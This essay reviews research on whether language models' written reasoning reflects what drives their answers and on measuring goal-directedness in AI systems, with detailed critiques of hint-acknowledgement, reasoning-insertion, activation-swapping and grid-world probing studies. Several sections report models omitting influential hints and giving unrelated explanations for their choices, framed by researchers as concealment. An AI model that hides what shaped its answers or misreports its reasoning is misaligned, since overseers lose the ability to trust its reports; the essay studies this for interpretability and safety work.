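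A model's stated reasoning may affect its answer even when editing that reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning can change greatly with little loss of accuracy. Inserting random text often made the reasoning more than 50% longer, and paraphrasing shortened it by about 60% for most models. A model may correct a bad step and return to the original answer. Forcing an immediate answer prevents this repair but also cuts off reasoning that the model would normally have used, so it is worth testing both with and without a forced answer.

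### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints could change answers without appearing in the reasoning (recounted in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

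Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. This gap does not establish Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, because a final answer normally leaves out much of the reasoning.

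Claim 4 can also be true when a system fails to mention a hint. System A never mentions its coin, but its rationale produces its answer. If a hint replaced the coin, system A would fail the hint test for not mentioning what caused its rationale, even though the rationale would still produce its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) similarly argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one.

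They measure the two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer, "old" the reasoning it writes without the hint, and "new" the reasoning it writes with the hint. On average over the questions:

- direct effect = p(hint, old) − p(no hint, old)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, new) − p(no hint, old)

Suppose p is 0.1 with no hint and the old reasoning. If adding only the hint raises p to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If replacing only the reasoning raises p to 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.5. The hint then works mostly through the model's written reasoning.

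In three small models, the usual test classified at least 80% of the switched cases as unfaithful. But for the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero in every model and set of questions, though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect was often similar in size, so the reasoning only partly explained the hint's effect. The automated judge that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of only 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on cases where no words from the hint appeared, and their findings held.

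Sampling more explanations also made it more likely that at least one would mention the professor. For one model, the chance was close to 90% with 16 samples. So the model can produce an explanation that includes the hint, but someone who reads only one explanation may not see it.

### Inserting a reason into the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the reasoning of three models. For example, when asking for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, they added a sentence telling the model to avoid Einstein, either because it hated humans or because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers, but in 7% to 44% after an insertion.

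This is strong evidence that the inserted text changed the output, but much weaker evidence that the reason in it did. Both versions contain a decision to avoid Einstein and a justification for it, and a model could follow the decision and ignore the justification, just as system B copies its announcement and ignores its rationale. In Qwen3-235B, the expected item still appeared in 8.1% of answers after the hateful justification and 7.1% after the milder one, as we would expect if the decision caused most of the change. The figures differed more in DeepSeek-R1, at 26.4% and 43.6%, but the hateful version also stated the decision more forcefully, which could explain the gap. To isolate the justification's effect, a researcher would have to change the justification while keeping the wording of the decision the same, or insert it without any decision.

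When asked why they had left the item out, the models gave the hateful justification in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and the milder one in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise they often gave unrelated explanations, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. If the justification had no effect, failing to mention it would not conceal a cause of the item's omission. But the unrelated explanations would still be wrong, because the inserted decision changed the answer.

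### States that a model can put into words

Editing a model's text does not test reasons that the model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each layer, they calculated how small changes to the state affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get one direction per word.

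To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. The researchers swapped the values of the model's internal state along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, which changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

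Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the number of legs.

They then used a separate method to find the full pattern for each intermediate concept. The word directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in this pattern, but swapping that part alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the relevant word directions fixed. A component's share of a pattern is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

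The experiments also show that a model can use one state to describe something and another to act on it. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The "Spanish" direction was active in all these tasks, but only some outputs depended on it. If the model explained that it had continued in Spanish because the passage was in Spanish, it would be right about the passage, but the state behind the explanation might not be the one that produced the continuation.

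A failed swap is weak evidence that the model did not use a concept, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. In one experiment that applied the same swaps across many kinds of question, only 76 of 192 trials succeeded, and the failures were concentrated in trials where the original word's direction was only weakly active.

Removing the strongest word directions also harmed the model's arithmetic less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This agrees with the finding that models depend more on their written reasoning when questions are hard.

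### Following the words or what they mean

A reason can cause an action without being what the person acts for. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused this, but he did not let go intentionally. For someone to act for a reason, then, the want and belief must cause the action in the right way, and Speaks notes that this way is difficult to spell out.

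Similarly, the sentence "the bus is cheaper" might make a language model more likely to answer "bus" only because it contains the word "bus". Deleting the sentence would then change the answer, but so would deleting a remark about the bus's colour. A researcher could instead replace the sentence with "the bus is more expensive", which keeps the word but supports the train. A complementary test is to reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased reasoning gave similar accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to depend on its exact phrasing.

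Passing these tests supports the claim that the model uses the sentence in a way that fits its meaning. The tests don't show whether the model's internal states are about fares or only about what texts say about fares, because every edit changes the text but not the real fares. Evidence from training, such as Dretske's structuring causes, is relevant to that question.

The tests also provide little evidence about the other part of Davidson's reason, the attitude in favour of saving money. System A might contain only a table with the entries "speed: train" and "price: bus". It would pass the original editing test every time. But if the researcher changed the prompt so that the train was cheaper, it would still output "bus" whenever the rationale was "price matters most".

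## Testing whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Someone could still say that the table with the entry "price: bus" aims to save money, since that description predicts its answers as long as the bus is cheaper. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking, arguing that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system where doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this strategy the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up.

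Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices* (2018). We gain nothing by saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because Newton's laws also predict the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For a game-playing program, the goal of winning gives a far shorter description than the program's mechanism does. They add that this is true even of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which can choose good moves without searching ahead.

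If having a goal depends only on behaviour, a mouse controlled by a lookup table has the goal of reaching the cheese as much as a mouse that plans, provided they behave alike. Their behaviour differs once an obstacle blocks the path, so a test on an open floor can't show whether a mouse has the goal in the sense that lets us predict what it does at a wall.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour much better than assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid. The cheese is to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The calculation has four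 steps:

1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects the move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every average utility that some behaviour could attain, find the most random behaviour that attains it.
4. From these behaviours, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse does, and subtract how well random guessing would predict it.

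Step 3 allows for incompetent mice as well as perfect ones. It uses the most random behaviour so that the prediction relies on the candidate goal and on no other assumption about the mouse. For a single decision, these behaviours have the form

q(move | cheese) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move)

The number β is the rationality parameter. At 0 the moves are random, at large positive values the best move is almost certain, and at large negative values the worst move is. With n possible moves, the score is then

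MEG = highest value, over β, of the average of [log q(move | cheese) − log(1/n)]

The average is over what the mouse actually does. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed, and the expected utility of a move accounts for later moves.

For the mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, the best β is ln 2, because exp(ln 2) / (exp(ln 2) + exp(−ln 2)) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50 nats. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats. The MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

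### Comparing the score with mutual information

Mutual information equals MEG for this mouse. The mouse goes left and right equally often, so H(move) is 0.69 nats. Given the position of the cheese, 0.50 nats of uncertainty remain, so I(cheese; move) is 0.19 nats. A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 has the same mutual information and the same MEG, with β at −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They note that anyone who dislikes the result can make MEG negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance.

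The measures agree with two directions because there is only one way to miss the cheese, but they can differ with four. A mouse that always reaches the cheese then scores 2 bits on both mutual information and MEG. A mouse that always moves to the cell clockwise of the cheese also has 2 bits of mutual information, but it never gets any cheese. The most random behaviour that never gets cheese chooses each of the other three moves with probability 1/3, whereas random guessing chooses each of the four moves with probability 1/4. The clockwise mouse's MEG for getting cheese is therefore log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Its MEG for reaching the cell clockwise of the cheese is 2 bits.

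Mutual information and MEG also differ when the environment never changes. If a mouse can go left or right but always goes left, and the cheese is always on the left, mutual information is 0 but the MEG for getting cheese is 0.69 nats. MEG is the same whether the mouse follows the smell of the cheese or goes left out of habit.

This table gives the scores with four directions, in bits:

| Mouse | I(cheese; move) | MEG for getting cheese | Highest MEG for any goal about the cheese's position and the mouse's final cell |
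|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clockwise mouse | 2 | 0.415 | 2 |
| Always north, cheese anywhere | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always north, cheese always north | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column has the same value in every row because, for any fixed habit, there is a utility function that fits it perfectly. If the researcher may choose any goal about where the cheese is and where the mouse ends up, the highest score is log n − H(move | cheese). This is the mutual information between move and cheese plus log n − H(move), which measures how far the moves are from being evenly spread. Neither term shows which outcome the mouse is after, so MEG is informative about goals only when the researcher has restricted the candidate goals beforehand.

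### What raises and lowers the score

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except 0, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. This is the reason for adjusting β. If β were always 1, a mouse that always got the cheese would seem more directed at cheese worth 2 than at cheese worth 1. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. Random behaviour scores 0 for everything, and the maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions. Longer tasks allow higher scores because each decision can add evidence, so it makes little sense to compare a score from a large environment with one from a small one.

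Another theorem implies that if the mouse's moves affect its later hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then its best score for a goal about getting cheese is at least as high as its best score for a goal about hunger. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers don't have to look far into the future for signs of a goal. But it also means that the more distant outcome can never score higher, even if hunger is what matters to the mouse. Mutual information had a similar bias towards the scent over the cheese.

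One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to four, the score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The agent behaved optimally each time, but reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent did so on purpose. A second score used the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, found with a neural network. This score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it cared only about those.

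The result also depends on where the agent acts. In the CoinRun levels used for training, the agent reaches the coin at the same moment it reaches the end, so MEG would be identical for the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest, for future work, applying the measure after interventions on the environment to separate true goals from ones that merely fit the original conditions. They also warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs, because any fixed way of responding is perfectly directed at its own actions.

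### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues deal with overly flexible goals by comparing two kinds of description. A device description lists what the system does in each situation, and an agent description gives a goal that the system pursues. If both kinds have equal prior probability, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The mouse can move in four directions and the cheese can be in four positions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 tables that assign a move to each position. If the mouse reaches the cheese in one trial at each position, a table chosen at random has a 1/256 chance of producing the same moves. The odds that the mouse is an agent are then 256 to 1, assuming that getting cheese is the only candidate goal and that agents make no errors. If the list instead has 256 goals, one for each table, the odds fall to 1 to 1, because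 each arbitrary goal takes a share of the prior probability.

In the experiments, an object moved around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. It was described either as an agent, whose possible goals were the balloons, or as a device that reacted to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. When the object went straight to a balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable as the device description. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. Objects that ran in circles or followed the walls counted as devices, though staying near the walls was not one of the candidate goals.

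One object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. An agent was the better explanation if the model allowed agents to change goals, but a device would have been if it did not. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and describe the probability as subjective. They propose giving shorter descriptions more weight in general, but a device description can include a planning program and a goal, so an agent description can be shorter by at most about the length of the planner. They therefore suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run.

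### Many starting points and one end

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses entropy without a utility function. A system that pursues a goal reaches it from many starting states, so the uncertainty about its state falls. For a mouse seeking cheese, the uncertainty about where the cheese is relative to the mouse falls from 2 bits at the start of a trial to 0 when the mouse reaches it. We can then infer nothing about the starting state from the final state, so on this account goal-directed behaviour involves a loss of information.

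Samengo claims that the correspondence also holds in reverse, so we can ascribe a goal wherever entropy falls. This criterion is too broad. The clockwise mouse also ends every trial in the same place relative to the cheese, and a marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom. Samengo answers that observers ascribe purpose only where they see no obvious source of order, or where describing the source would take too much effort. The bowl is an obvious source, so we don't need to ascribe a goal to the marble.

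The observer also chooses the system's boundary. In Maxwell's thought experiment, a demon collects gas in the left half of a box by opening a small door only to molecules heading left. An observer who looks only at the gas sees its entropy fall and might conclude that the gas has the goal of shrinking. If the observer includes the demon's memory in the system, the total entropy stays constant, because the memory holds the information about where the molecules started. This is a good reason to state a system's boundaries before making a claim about its goals. Some boundaries are still better than others, since a boundary around the gas alone gives poor predictions when the demon is absent.

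### Separating goals from ability

A mouse can miss the cheese because it doesn't care about it or because it has a bad nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

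The mouse that finds the cheese with probability 0.8 would find it half the time by choosing at random. If its nose is perfect, it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, 0.8 is the best it can do, so it scores 1. MEG can also account for the unreliable nose if the causal model includes what the mouse smells. The mouse then always makes the best choice given the scent, and its MEG rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats.

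In one of the tasks Everitt and colleagues gave language models, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers also gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate a block's height. They used its errors on that task to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally carefully when building. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 16.5 cm and the simulated towers 17 cm, the model would score 0.75, because its towers beat the random ones by 1.5 cm and the simulated towers beat them by 2 cm.

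The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025. Every model measured the blocks less often when this was part of a larger task, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. The score also differed from ability. No model was perfect on a task that required both planning and building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used almost all the skill they had shown on the separate parts. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap between its performance and its abilities.

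The score concerns only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to keep their outputs short, and a model that measures each block once could be consistently pursuing brevity. A low score is therefore evidence against only the stated goal, and the model may have others. The method also assumes that a small task requires less motivation than a large one. If a model were careless in the small task too, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

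### Is there a fact about the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score.

Some of their cases concern goals that the system cannot affect. In a room with no cheese, a mouse that is looking for cheese may behave just like one that is wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good at reaching the hole. They correctly conclude that MEG rates all behaviour in such cases as equally goal-directed. But the rating is always 0, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal. The cases therefore show that an experiment can fail to detect a mouse's goal, but not that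 the measure finds goals where there are none.

The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese that it can eat immediately. Adding a condition to any of these goals gives another candidate. A researcher can test some of them, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but no experiment can test them all. The problem arose in CliffWorld, where the search settled on a narrower goal than the one that had determined the behaviour. A sensible response is to describe the goal only as specifically as the experiments allow. They may support "it seeks food of some kind" well without supporting "it seeks cheese".

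The third problem arises when several agents respond to one another. With two mice in the grid, one may move away from the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell or because it is trying to mislead the other. If each mouse's move depends on the other's, the causal model contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. If the mice react only to earlier moves, representing each time step separately removes the loop. But each mouse may still be predicting what the other will predict, and the number of strategies to consider grows exponentially. A researcher could fix one mouse's behaviour and score the other, as long as the report states which partner it was scored with.

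Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to measure their goals. That would help show whether a system is safe in conditions like those simulated. But to predict its behaviour in other conditions, people would have to generalise from what they saw, and a hypothesis about the system's goal is one of the main ways to do that.

### Looking for goals inside a network

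*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a classifier to look for signs of goals. Xu and Rivera generate policies, or rules for acting, in different ways. One procedure picks a policy at random. Another picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A third restricts the reward to a few states, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is how many times more likely it is under one of these procedures than under a less goal-directed one. If the two procedures are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

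They then tried something similar with the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, calculating the loss from every token (a word or piece of a word), from ten random tokens in each text, or from one. A classifier learnt to distinguish the copies by their activations. When tested on copies trained with a different set of problems, it still scored the one-token copies highest and the every-token copies lowest.

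This supports claim 1, that the activations carry information about how the copies were trained, but it is weak evidence about goals. Xu and Rivera treat a loss on few tokens as analogous to a reward in few states, but predicting one random token does not require a model to look ahead. The one-token copies also received much less feedback, so the classifier may have detected how much training had changed each copy. To support claim 5, the researchers would need to show that high-scoring copies adjust their behaviour to reach an outcome more often than low-scoring ones do.

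Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so there may be no common internal pattern to find. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice, which they take to show that the animals track their progress through a task without having to represent its goal explicitly. To test whether goals can be found inside networks, they trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but concede that a different kind of classifier might have succeeded.

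That caveat deserves more weight than it gets. Anyone with a network's weights can run it on new points from both tasks and see which it separates correctly. If the tasks require different boundaries, this will usually reveal which task the network learnt, so the weights carry the information and the classifiers failed to extract it. If one boundary would work for both tasks, there was little reason to expect the networks to differ.

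The test is also weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, which uses activations instead of weights. Networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. Comparing the networks' activations on identical inputs avoids some of this difficulty, especially when the networks are all fine-tuned copies of one model. Also, a network that sorts points into two groups isn't pursuing an outcome in any demanding sense, so even a successful classifier would have identified the network's task rather than a goal.

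### Working backwards from behaviour to a reward

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer from a system's behaviour which reward function it is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Skalse and Abate for two weaknesses of such methods: the behaviour may fit more than one reward function, and the researcher may have the wrong model of how the system turns rewards into behaviour.

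If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the formula for q determines only the product of β and the difference in utility between getting and missing the cheese, which must be ln 4, or about 1.39. The mouse may care a lot about cheese and be careless, or care a little and be more careful. It may even dislike cheese and be worse than random at avoiding it, since the product of two negative numbers is also positive. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that β is positive, but the behaviour does not show that it is.

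Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. The clockwise mouse could want cheese but smell it a quarter turn away from its true direction, or it could smell correctly and want to be in the cell clockwise of the cheese. According to Arghal and colleagues, Bellot and colleagues proved strict limits on what anyone can infer about a system's goals when its internal model differs from its real environment, or when conditions differ from those in which it was observed. More trials on the same floor would not distinguish these explanations of the mouse's behaviour. Letting it see the cheese might, because a mouse that wants cheese could then correct its course.

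Arghal and colleagues, however, report that behaviour can in principle identify a system's goal if the system sees everything relevant, always maximises its utility and generalises perfectly, and if the observer can design new environments for it. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. Still, researchers have some control over the environments, and testing a system in new ones is how they can tell whether it seeks cheese or warmth, or a coin or the end of a level.

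### Recent tests of language models

*Defining AI Agents* describes a new protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) for grading AI systems on aspects of intention, including purpose.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) bases its grade for purpose on whether the system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Stability is relevant to claim 5, but a mouse that always goes north is also hard to redirect, so this kind of test needs cases where the system must change its actions to keep the same goal.

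Arghal and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids to a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and the walls denser, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to accuracy. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

With the door removed and the useless key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. When there was a door, fetching the key looked like a step towards the goal, and the success rate would not have revealed any other reason for it. These results suggest that the model also tends to pick up keys whether or not they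 are useful, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games and puzzles it has read about.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The map was coarse, but it roughly preserved the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. The map helps with the problem of mistaken beliefs, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the map. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses the map to choose its moves, a researcher would have to change the goal's position in the model's internal state, without changing the text of the grid, and see whether the model moves toward the new position.

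## Judging one case from measurement to verdict

The grid-world study offers evidence on all five claims, so we can judge it from start to finish. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B square grids written as text, with sides of 7 to 15 cells and six wall densities. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids. At every step, the prompt showed the whole current grid, and the model wrote its reasoning and then named one move. The researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt and again after the reasoning, just before the move.

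### What the activations carry

The map probe was a small neural network that took the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and labelled that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding (a position outside a smaller grid). It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best, on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on those grids. Arghal and colleagues infer from this difference that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

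That inference is unsafe, because a linear probe could hardly do this task no matter how the model stored the goal. Its score for "goal" is a weighted sum of the activations and the two coordinates. Moving one cell to the right therefore changes the score by the same amount in every grid, so the probe cannot reliably pick out column 3 in one grid and column 8 in another. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's row and column from the activations alone.

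The 70% should also be compared with a baseline. In the example grids in the prompts, all the outer cells are walls. If this is true of every grid, a probe could label 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid from their coordinates alone. Arghal and colleagues report no results for a probe given only the coordinates, or for one trained on a network with random weights.

The goal's position is better evidence, because coordinates alone do not reveal it. The cell that the probe rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two steps from the real one, even on 15 × 15 grids. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere inside the outer walls, always guessing the middle of such a grid would be off by about 6.5 steps on average. So the activations carry information about roughly where the goal is.

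The researchers also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had reasoned, the best decoder got the next move right 66.49% of the time. If the four moves are equally common, Fano's inequality, which turns error rates into limits on uncertainty, implies that the decoder's input contains at least 0.55 of a possible 2 bits of information about the move. Arghal and colleagues note that the model's next move is almost certain by then, so the true figure is probably much higher.

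The evidence for longer plans is weak. Before any reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, but routes through a grid are not random. The decoder got the first move right in 41.5% of runs. If each move repeats the previous one with probability 0.6, a decoder that just repeated its first move would get all five right in 5.4% of runs (0.415 × 0.6⁴).

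The decoded sequence is a forecast of what the model will do on later prompts, whereas "plan" also suggests something that the model stores and then carries out. Each prompt contained only the current grid, so the model had to work out each later move afresh. An activation from the first step could affect the second move only through where the first move left the agent.

### Whether the moves depend on the map

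To test for causal dependence, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They kept the pairs on which the model moved optimally both times, then copied activations from one run into the other. Patching a single layer did not change the move in any of 456 runs, including those that patched layer 15 at the end of the prompt, where the probe had found the map. Patching all layers at once changed the model's moves, but only when the patch was applied to the tokens that spelled out the grid or to the token just before the action.

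We learn little about the map from either of those successes. Copying every layer at the grid tokens has nearly the same effect as putting the other grid in the prompt, so it shows only that the model responds to its prompt. Copying every layer at the token before the action copies the answer, because the model computes its next word from the final layer. The moves clearly depend on the text of the grid, but we still don't know whether they depend on the decoded map.

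The failures don't show that the map has no effect on behaviour, either. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over several layers, so changing one would leave the others intact. The model can also reread the grid's text while it reasons, and so recover whatever a patch at the end of the prompt removed. Networks of this kind can contain maps that affect behaviour. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes work by Spies and colleagues, who found causal world models in networks trained on mazes.

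### Mistakes that fit the map

When sprayed scent misleads the mouse, its move is wrong for the real floor but right for the floor its state represents. Arghal and colleagues looked for the same pattern by working out the best moves at each step on both the true grid and the decoded map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

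If the map caused those mistakes, this would be good evidence for misrepresentation, and so for claim 3. But some agreement would arise by chance. When the goal lies diagonally from the agent on an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so a map with the goal in a random place would make a given mistake look optimal about half the time. Chance agreement would be lower in a maze with a single route, and the observed rate did fall from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in the densest mazes. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

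The probe might also derive the map from the move. The activations already carry some information about the next move before the model reasons. If they favour a mistaken move to the left, the probe could use this to place the goal on the left, and the map would match the mistake without having caused it.

We should also count the moves that were wrong on the map but right on the true grid. The rates that Arghal and colleagues report imply that, on 7 × 7 grids, about 1.3 moves in 100 were optimal only on the map and 8.6 only on the true grid. On 15 × 15 grids, there were about 13 in 100 of each kind. So when a move was optimal on only one of the two, that was the true grid at least as often as the map. Errors in the probe could explain this, since it tends to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, and the model's own map may be better than the decoded one.

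The researchers tried to allow for the blur by accepting several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. The map then accounted for more of the moves than the true grid, which had only one position for each. However, if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any candidate, adding candidates can only raise the score.

### What changes during reasoning

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.49%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the choice of a move.

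We would expect this both if the layout were the model's reason for its move, as claim 4 requires, and if the layout had played no part, because activations just before an answer have to carry the answer however the model arrived at it. The layout also may not have disappeared, since the grid is still in the prompt and the probe covered only a few tokens at the end of the reasoning.

The 41.5% is more informative. If the system chose its move first and then wrote a justification, the move should be decodable before the writing starts, but the decoder found only partial signs of one. This is weak evidence that the reasoning contributes to the choice, since a better decoder might have found more. To test claim 4, a researcher could change the goal's position in the written reasoning, leave the grid unchanged and make the model answer immediately.

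### The useless key

The behavioural evidence for claim 5 doesn't depend on the map. The model did about as well when the grid was rotated or reflected and when the start and goal changed places, which rules out a fixed habit like the CoinRun agent's. It also succeeded at fetching the key to a locked door. Together, these results are good evidence that its moves are directed at the goal square, at least when the prompt tells it to go there.

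The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, which is a complication. If obtaining keys were a second goal, we would expect the model to accept long detours and get round obstacles to reach one, but there is little sign of this. Its moves on those grids were 97.2% optimal, and it reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs. Three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key, but on an open floor about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given object. Where two routes were equally short, taking the one with the key added no steps. Arghal and colleagues say that the key lowered the success rate there, from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about 100 runs on each grid the difference could easily be due to chance.

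They suggest a learned association with games, which is plausible, but the prompt is a more direct source of the behavior. It includes an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door, and its worked example contains both a key and a door. A model that applied this instruction without checking for a door would behave the same way, and it would be making a mistake about the task.

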